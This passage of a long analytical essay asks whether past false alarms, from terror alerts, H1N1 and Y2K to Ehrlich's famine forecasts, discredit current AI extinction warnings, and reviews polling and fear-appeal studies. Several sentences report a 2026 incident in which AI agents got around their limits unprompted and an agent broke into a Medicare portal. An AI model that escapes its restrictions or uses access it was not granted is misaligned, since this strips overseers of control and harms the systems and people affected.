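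Politics can also affect how people respond to warnings. In 2026, officials in Wellington, New Zealand, ordered people to leave coastal homes before a huge swell. One buoy recorded a wave of about ten metres, but the swell did little damage on shore, and people asked whether the city had overreacted. Two months earlier, a mayor elsewhere on the North Island had refused to declare an emergency before a cyclone and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, argue that the problem in such cases is more distrust of institutions than fatigue with warnings. They want officials to publish a review after each emergency and involve local people in choosing the thresholds for the next one. This might reassure people who doubt the forecast, but may do little to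 change the minds of those who dislike the government.

### The terror alert that never reached green

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced a colour-coded scale of terrorist threat. It ran from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The level started at yellow, and officials raised it to orange several times but never lowered it to blue or green. The level for flights stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended in 2011.

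These alerts were not necessarily false alarms, because the police may have prevented some attacks. Their main weakness was that they were always on, so they gave people almost no information, and officials rarely said what the threat was or what anyone should do about it. In 2009 a government task force found that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst lacked confidence in it.

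People also suspected political motives. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had pressed him to raise the threat level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered whether their reasons were political. They denied it, and the level did not change. But the public couldn't see the intelligence, so it had no way to tell a politically motivated alert from a real one.

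The alerts that replaced the colours in 2011 describe a threat and have an end date, so officials have to make a new decision to keep one in force. This is a better design, but it doesn't force officials to stop issuing warnings. In 2015 the department began to issue longer-lasting bulletins, and it often followed one with another as soon as the first expired.

### A pandemic milder than people feared

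On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a new strain of H1N1 influenza a pandemic. Governments bought huge quantities of vaccine, but most people who caught the virus recovered without trouble. By the time the WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, far fewer than many people had feared.

Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. The German doctor and politician Wolfgang Wodarg called the outbreak a "false pandemic", and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of wasted money and unjustified fear. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that companies that made flu drugs had paid some of the experts who helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance.

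An independent committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the response in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it criticized the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, which made the suspicions harder to answer, and for not describing the pandemic's severity consistently.

The declaration was correct by the WHO's own definition. A pandemic depended on how widely a new virus had spread, not on how many people it killed, and this one had spread around the world. Most of its victims were never tested, so researchers later had to estimate the death toll, which they put at roughly 280,000 in the first year. But many people took "pandemic" to mean a catastrophe like 1918, and by that standard the declaration looked like a false alarm. An accurate warning can still lose trust if people hear a stronger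 claim than the experts made.

It is harder to say whether the episode made people stop listening. In France, fewer than one person in ten got the pandemic vaccine, and fewer older people got ordinary flu vaccines in the following years, but worries about vaccine safety could explain much of this. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, people around the world changed their lives drastically. By then they could see hospitals filling up, so the memory of 2009 mattered less than it might have if a warning had been the only evidence.

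### When nobody sounds the all-clear

People in the southeastern survey badly misjudged how often tornado warnings were false, even though a typical county had received about a dozen warnings in five years and each usually expired within an hour. People have far less evidence for judging extinction warnings. Asteroid warnings are easier to check because astronomers can often rule out an impact within weeks.

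Without a record to check, people have to judge the warner in other ways. In Trainor's study, people who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were less common, while the actual number of false alarms had no clear effect on how common people thought they were. If the same is true of AI, people who already distrust the industry will remember more failed warnings than people who share its fears. Tone may matter too, since someone who sounded certain of disaster is easier to dismiss after a quiet year than someone who gave it a one-in-ten chance.

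Time alone can also make a warning seem false. A researcher who says that AI could kill everyone within ten years hasn't been proved wrong after three, but each uneventful year may make her sound less believable. No one can announce that the danger has passed, so people will decide for themselves when they have waited long enough, many of them probably before the ten years are up.

The Doomsday Clock is more like the colour-coded terror alert than a tornado siren, because people can't tell when one of its warnings has ended. Studies of repeated false alarms are therefore weak evidence about whether people will tire of it. Experience with the terror alert suggests that indifference is at least as great a danger as disbelief.

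The sacrifice required is also very different. A family that spends twenty minutes in the basement for nothing loses very little, which may be why so many people feel relieved afterwards. A government that halted AI development for ten years would cause large losses for companies, workers and perhaps patients waiting for new medicines. If no catastrophe followed, some people would be grateful for the caution, but others would ask why they had given up so much.

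## Do past predictions of disaster that failed discredit new ones?

Some people who dismiss a new warning may just be tired of warnings, but others argue that experts have predicted disaster many times and life has gone on. The psychologist Steven Pinker is probably the best-known defender of this view. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he complained of a "drumbeat of doom" from people who write about the risks of technology.

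Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Experts have often predicted disasters.
2. Most of those disasters did not happen.
3. So experts who predict disaster are usually wrong.
4. The new warnings about AI are predictions of the same kind.
5. So the new warnings deserve little weight.

The argument that failed predictions of disaster discredit new ones became popular again in autumn 2026. A week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the philosopher Carissa Véliz called humanity's record of predicting disruptive events "abysmal" in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026). She thought anyone who panics at a technology executive's alarming statement hasn't read enough about the history of prediction. In October, The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) carried the claim that "dire predictions" have accompanied every supposedly dangerous advance.

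Not every era has feared that technological progress would end in catastrophe. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), people once discussed progress widely without that fear. The closest thing to it was the "coal question", the idea that industrial civilization would collapse when the coal ran out. Intellectuals knew about it, but it made almost no impression on the public.

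Pinker also thinks constant warnings do harm, which could be true even if the warnings are correct. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that we should focus on looking after ourselves and those we love. In an op-ed, he criticized "moaning about doom". *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), a reply to the op-ed, asks how a small number of people working on AI safety could be a serious problem.

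### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate because he was tired of Pinker calling people like him paranoid. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport. He said that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than who persuades an audience. He denied insulting anyone but stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous".

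Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, then turned the argument from failed predictions against Pinker by listing times when Pinker had underestimated AI. On 23 November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, citing "AI 2027", a forecast scenario that Alexander had helped to write and that was published in April 2025. Pinker pointed out that the year its authors had thought most likely was about six weeks away.

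But if 2027 passes without disaster, that would not refute the forecast. As Pinker acknowledged, the authors' median dates were later than 2027. They could, for example, have considered 2027 the most likely single year while giving it only a 20 per cent chance, which would leave an 80 per cent chance of getting through it safely. In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030, so 2027 would also be too early to test the scenario's worst ending.

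Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker dismissed estimates such as Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". She noticed that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

### Where the argument can fail

Alexander had already attacked the sceptics' argument in 2024, after reading a social media thread which argued that people once feared coffee, but it turned out to be safe, and so will AI. He replied that he could just as easily list dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and global warming. A few failed predictions show that experts are sometimes wrong, but to show that they are usually wrong, a sceptic would have to count the needless panics and the neglected dangers and find more panics. Alexander doubted that anyone had done so.

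He admitted that his own side makes the same mistake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky tells similar stories about Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi. All three examples show that experts can wrongly call something impossible, which hardly anyone denies, but they don't show how often this happens.

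How someone found an example also matters. If a sceptic went looking for a failed prediction, his audience learns only that at least one exists. They would learn a little more from a case chosen at random from all the warnings experts have given.

Another reply is that the old warnings and the new ones are too different to compare. Many of the people who worried about coffee were rulers who feared that coffee houses would breed revolutions. The atomic scientists are a closer match for AI researchers, since they too were warning about something they had helped to make. Their Franck Report of June 1945 predicted that other countries could overcome America's head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

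A sceptic can fairly answer that this is one more selected example. Pinker has a better reason for treating AI warnings as a special case, and it doesn't depend on anyone's record. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him complaining that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. If a disaster requires six things to go wrong, and each has an even chance given the ones before it, the probability of disaster is less than 2 per cent. The reply is that there may be many routes to disaster, and that a 2 per cent chance of human extinction would still be alarming.

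Alexander has also questioned whether the old warnings failed. In his story, a man plans to take an untested drug, and a friend warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe. The man takes it and is fine. The friend gives the same warning at 250 milligrams and again at 500, and each time nothing happens. The man decides his friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams, and dies. The friend had only warned that some dose might eventually kill him, not that any particular dose would.

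Each new AI model is more capable than the last, so failed predictions about earlier models often don't necessarily discredit warnings about later ones. But if this defence is used to excuse every failure, a bad warning can persist indefinitely. Experts would deserve more trust if they said in advance what they expect to see if they are right, and by when.

Expert warnings, like smoke alarms, can deserve attention even if most of them are false. If nine in ten such warnings fail, the chance that the next one is right is still one in ten, which is close to Evan Hubinger's figure for the risk from AI. Many people who give such warnings expect to look foolish. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander put the risk from AI at 33 per cent and pointed out that he therefore expected to get through safely in most futures.

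One of Alexander's readers proposed that dangers usually fail to appear when the person warning of them gains from being believed. This narrower rule is easier to defend, and it is a good reason to be wary of a company that sells both a dangerous product and protection from it. The rule applies less well to Coxon, who gave up shares before he spoke.

### How some famous warnings turned out

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialized in butterflies, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He was wrong. Terrible famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other countries in that decade, but they killed far fewer people. Since then, the world's population has more than doubled while food per person has increased.

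Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the famines. New high-yield wheat and rice mainly did that, and plant breeders had been working on the wheat since the 1940s. His own proposals could have made things worse, because he supported a plan to stop sending food to countries it classed as beyond help.

Ehrlich also lost a well-known bet he made in 1980 with the economist Julian Simon, who said that the prices of five metals would fall over the next ten years. Economists later checked other ten-year periods in the twentieth century and found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most of them. So the bet is weaker evidence against him than his failed predictions of famine.

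In *The Limits to Growth*, published four years after Ehrlich's book, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model to project population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources to 2100. They concluded that if nothing changed, growth would probably end in a sudden decline within a hundred years. Critics often say the team predicted that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from a table showing how long the reserves known at the time would last if consumption kept growing, and the same table gives much later dates for reserves five times as large.

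People still dispute whether *The Limits to Growth* was right. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the model with thirty years of data and found that the world had stayed fairly close to the path that leads to collapse. But the model mostly showed growth in those years, which many people who expected no collapse would also have predicted. The real test is whether decline follows in the first half of this century, as it does on that path.

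The ozone layer is the best example of an averted disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers disputed this for years. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to cut CFCs. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world without that agreement and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. Because the chemistry is well understood, the simulation is much better evidence than a warner's word that things would have been worse.

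The year-2000 computer bug is a harder case. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date changed. Some of the danger was real. A computer in Sheffield that nobody had fixed miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

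In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker compared the programmers who took credit for preventing a Y2K disaster to a man who sells elephant repellent and points to the absence of elephants. He noted that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no trouble either. This is good evidence that some of the money spent on preparations was wasted. But those who hadn't prepared often used software that its makers had already repaired, so they benefited from the warning too. The warning probably prevented serious failures, though not the collapse some people feared.

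People have also ignored warnings that proved right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain banned the last common type 101 years later. According to PreventionWeb, a second collection from the agency describes companies that hid or ignored evidence of risk and scientists who played it down, sometimes under pressure, as well as five cases in which a quick response helped. Warnings about sudden disasters can be ignored too. Researchers had said for years that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina did in 2005.

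These examples show that all four outcomes happen, but not how often each one does. The agency chose the cases for its first collection because the warnings had been right, just as sceptics choose Ehrlich because he was wrong.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms about health or the environment. The European Environment Agency had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called false alarms.

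A case counted as a real false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Reviews by international bodies were consulted first, then national reviews, then individual studies.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain; ozone loss; passive smoking and lung cancer |
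| Scientists hadn't settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones; genetically modified organisms |
| Governments never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer; the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976; saccharin; irradiated food; a disease of maize |

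People had dismissed 28 real dangers as false alarms, so any list of failed warnings is likely to include some that didn't fail.

The figure of four out of 88 is less useful for judging how often warnings are wrong, because it doesn't count false alarms that governments never acted on, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Among the 32 cases where the evidence clearly showed either a real risk or a false alarm, one in eight was a false alarm. Counting all 11 cases in which governments never acted as false alarms too would raise this to about one in three. That is probably too high, because a few of those 11, such as the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, did harm people.

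The undecided group is large partly because it is hard to prove that anything is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer. Some of the undecided cases have since become clearer. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

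Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. They also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments overlooked, but their study of alleged false alarms can't establish that, because it doesn't count the overlooked dangers in the same way. The cases come from people who were complaining about regulation, so they aren't a fair sample of all warnings.

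Hardly any of the 88 involve a sudden catastrophe. The closest match to an extinction warning is the swine flu alarm. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and as far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The experts who met President Gerald Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country.

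Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because some of them had developed a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died. But one adviser had suggested a good alternative, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus returned, and the committee voted unanimously without properly discussing his idea.

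### What quiet years can prove

Sceptics often point out that humanity has survived every danger so far. If the risk of a catastrophe is the same each year, the chance of getting through a number of years without one is:

chance of a quiet record = (1 − yearly risk)^(number of years)

Going 79 years without a nuclear war, as the world has since 1947, is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent.

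Suppose someone in 1947 had thought the annual risk of catastrophe was equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent, an average of 0.55 per cent. After 79 years without a catastrophe, she should be about 67 per cent confident in the lower figure, which reduces her average only to 0.40 per cent. It would take about 254 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

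The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same. That assumption is doubtful for nuclear weapons and clearly wrong for AI, since the warnings are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. Years spent with weaker models provide little evidence about stronger ones, as in Alexander's story about the drug.

Pinker has argued in a debate that fear of an apocalypse at one time isn't correlated with catastrophe later, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro objected that this argument fails for extinction. If 1,000 planets each faced a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 faced a 0.1 per cent risk, about 450 of the first group and 920 of the second would still have people after 79 years. On every one of those surviving planets, a sceptic could truthfully say that all predictions of extinction had failed.

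Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some think survival favours the lower risk by about two to one, since about two-thirds of the inhabited planets are the safer kind. Others think survival is no evidence either way, because nobody can observe their own extinction. On either view, a perfect record of survival is at most weak evidence that the danger is small.

This effect doesn't excuse Ehrlich. Famines and most wars and epidemics leave survivors, so people can fairly count failed predictions of mass death. Alexander points out that many mass deaths have happened, including the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. But few people foresaw any of these long in advance, so they are better evidence that disasters happen than that experts can predict them.

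### The record on AI

People who warn about AI have made some bad predictions. Around 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that powerful nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would by default wipe out humanity. He later told readers to treat his writing from that period as obsolete. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later there was a shortage of radiologists. By November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", had moved his own estimate for human-level AI from 2028 to around 2030.

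A forecast that comes true slightly late loses less credibility than one that never comes true, and two years is a small delay for a forecast about a new technology. But if forecasters keep moving the date back as it approaches, people have good reason to stop relying on the forecast.

Sceptics often mention GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that the model was "too dangerous to release". Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions and then the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

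The warning about GPT-2 itself was close to a false alarm, but OpenAI had been more cautious in making it than the headlines suggested. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It was also worried about what later systems could do, and those systems did flood the internet with machine-written text. The episode is weak evidence for or against extinction warnings, since OpenAI had not said that GPT-2 could threaten humanity.

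The sceptics' record is at least as bad. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a 2022 email debate about whether larger models would keep getting smarter. Pinker and three other sceptics were mostly more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander expected larger models to get over such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but a year later GPT-4 could do the sum.

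In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. Alexander points out that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of flowing liquids. Yann LeCun made a similar mistake in January 2022 when he said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, a chatbot could explain this.

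Alexander chose these examples to embarrass Pinker, so they share some of the weakness he saw in the coffee story. But they are far more relevant, because they come from the same person on the same subject. Alexander's side has clearly done better at predicting whether AI would become much more capable, though that is a smaller question than whether AI will kill everyone.

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, which the company called a "warning shot", is better evidence on whether people can control AI. Omohundro and others had argued for years that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire more resources and get around limits on what it can do. In the break-in, AI agents got around their limits without anyone asking them to.

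Suppose an incident like this had a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2026 if the warners are right about how hard AI is to control, and a 20 per cent chance if they are wrong. Someone who had given the warners a 10 per cent chance of being right should raise that to 25 per cent after the incident. The figures are only illustrative, but a sceptic whose estimate doesn't change at all should be able to explain why the incident was just as likely if the warners are wrong.

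Some sceptics answer that software has always had security holes. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws this lesson from a separate case, in which an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme. He thinks the real danger from AI is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a future "machine god". He may be right that better security would have stopped the agent. But an ordinary security hole is more worrying when an agent is looking for a way out, and agents that are better at hacking will find holes that people have missed.

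## Do warnings change what the public thinks and does, and do they cost scientists trust?

Many Americans already believe the worst warnings about AI, but few treat AI as a political priority. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). It found that 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues.

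Only about 2 per cent of voters both expected AI to end humanity and ranked it among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction cared more about other issues. Most of the voters who gave AI priority didn't think extinction was likely, and may have been worried about something more immediate, such as their jobs.

Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast. He compares AI to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was always unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

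Telling a pollster that humanity is doomed takes no effort, and some people who say so may never have thought about it before. But a voter can also sincerely worry about extinction and still rank AI low, because she sees nothing that either party or her own vote could do about it.

### What people say when pollsters ask about extinction

The share of people who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on the question. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and a second YouGov (2023) survey repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives results for almost the same wording a year later. Other polls asked how likely or how great the danger was. They include a YouGov survey for Yahoo News, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026),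 and a Public First poll for Politico, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The most recent poll in the table is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| When | Who answered | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned |
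| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | The same | 43% concerned |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,110 adults | Almost the same | 36% concerned |
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
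| Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

The figure rises from 27 per cent in the last poll before Jacob Coxon's resignation to 73 per cent in the last poll after it, but much of that gap probably comes from differences in how the questions were worded. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent can truthfully say both that it is unlikely and that she is very concerned about it. It is also easier to agree that AI could "potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race.

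Some of the answers are hard to take as forecasts. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of respondents called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity. That is far gloomier than Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade, which caused a stir. Among people in the Yahoo survey who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful. A useful product can still be dangerous, but this suggests that many people's fear of AI makes little difference to their daily lives.

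Concern fell across the first three rows, which are the fairest comparison over time. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out between the April and November surveys, but Americans were no more worried in November than in April. The pause letter had come out just before the April survey, so Americans may have been unusually worried that month.

Opinion then seems to have split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

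### Did September 2026 change anything?

Support for strict rules was high before most people could have heard of Coxon. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the bill the week before the resignation. The firm released its results the day after Coxon's posts, so it had probably done most of its interviews before them. Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 per cent supported it.

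A week later, the Politico poll asked people to choose between pausing AI because it was already "good enough" and continuing for its benefits, and 48 per cent chose a pause. This doesn't mean that support had dropped by 20 points, because people tend to say yes to a proposal described on its own, and fewer choose it when they have to weigh it against something else. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent preferred slowing down and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

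Only one of these polls has a good baseline. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. After the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents and the September warnings, the figure was 53 per cent, so the large shift came before Coxon spoke. Gallup (2026) likewise found that Americans' views of AI, especially those of young adults, worsened in 2026 after improving for two years.

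Coxon could have changed people's minds about extinction without changing their minds about daily life. The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a survey from 18 to 21 September, offers some support for this. But none of these polls can show a lasting effect, because none asked the same question about extinction shortly before the resignation, just after it and again some months later.

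At the midterm elections on 3 November, two months after the most widely read warning in the history of AI, voters still ranked other issues above AI and still opposed superintelligence, much as they had in June. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the top concerns. *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026) found that about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported another survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI. More than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

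Data centres were the AI issue that did move politicians. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. In CBS News exit polls that November, large majorities of voters opposed having a data centre in their community (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Much of this anger was about electricity bills, so it is hardly a success for the people who warn about extinction. Data centres are also built in particular places, so neighbours can go to a planning meeting and try to stop them.

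### An hour with a persuasive speaker

Polls taken months apart can't separate the effect of a warning from the effects of everything else that happened in between. Questioning the same people immediately before and after they hear a warning is a closer test. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years, did this at a public event in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a 13-minute talk by Soares on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised objections, and then questions from the audience.

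About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The change was smaller than it sounds, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, and the median moved up by one range. The average answer rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the audience didn't change their answer. People who attend an event for a book with that title are also unlikely to be typical. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their median was 5 per cent.

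The differences within the audience are more revealing:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups started with similar estimates, so their starting points don't explain why the newcomers moved more. The newcomers had probably never heard the arguments, whereas the others had already taken them into account. People should move more when evidence is new to them, but they would also do so if a skilful speaker gave them a bad argument. The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers after about an hour with one advocate. Only two of the ten experts changed their minds, so the experts' small drop could easily be chance.

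The study can't show whether any of this lasted, because the second survey took place the same evening. It also had no comparison group, and some people may have given higher numbers because they felt the occasion called for it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this last problem and say anonymous answers should have reduced it.

The audience also rated the 2023 sentence that calls extinction risk a global priority. Agreement rose from 93 per cent before the talk to 96 per cent afterwards, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 per cent of voters had also agreed. That is far more than the 6 per cent who put AI among their top two issues, but people can agree that something is a global priority without ranking it above other issues.

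### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Critics of the pause letter feared that it would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. They randomly gave people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about a range of dangers.

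Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People were more concerned about the present harms whatever they had read. In the Quinnipiac poll, which came out after weeks of news about rogue AI agents, 52 per cent of Americans still said they were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. An earlier YouGov survey found that 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, while 41 per cent feared that a technology would end the human race.

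So the distraction argument looks wrong about the public's concern, at least in the short term. It could still be right about politicians. People can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend that afternoon on faulty software in the courts. Experiments that show headlines to volunteers can't settle whether warnings displace other political work in this way.

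### Frightening people, and giving them something to do

Rabinowitch hoped that the Clock would frighten people into rationality, and psychologists have spent decades testing whether fear has that effect. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people in total. Most of the studies tested health messages, such as those showing smokers what smoking does to the lungs.

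Frightening messages had a modest effect. The average person who got one scored higher on attitudes, intentions or behaviour than about 61 per cent of people in the comparison groups, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired, which contradicts the common claim that scaring people just makes them disengage. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people that they could act against the danger and that doing so would work. Frightening messages were also better at persuading people to do something once, such as get screened, than at changing a habit.

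An extinction warning arouses fear but usually doesn't tell people what they can do to reduce the danger. A smoker can quit, but it isn't clear what an ordinary person is meant to do about self-improving AI. When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, its board likewise addressed all its detailed requests to governments and told citizens only that they "must insist" on their leaders taking action.

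*"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, describes two small British studies of how people respond to images of climate change. Dramatic pictures of disaster held people's attention and made the issue seem important, but also left them feeling that nothing they did would matter. Pictures of ordinary measures, such as saving energy at home, made people feel able to act but made climate change seem less important.

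The study conflicts less with the findings of Tannenbaum and colleagues than its title suggests. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole asked people how images made them feel, not what they did afterwards, and one person has much less control over a climate disaster than over smoking a cigarette. Together, the findings favour warnings that pair the danger with an action the audience can take. But if the action is small, people may reasonably conclude that the danger is small too, and if experts disagree about what would help, as the signers of the 2023 sentence did, they have no action to offer.

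### Does the Clock make people ill?

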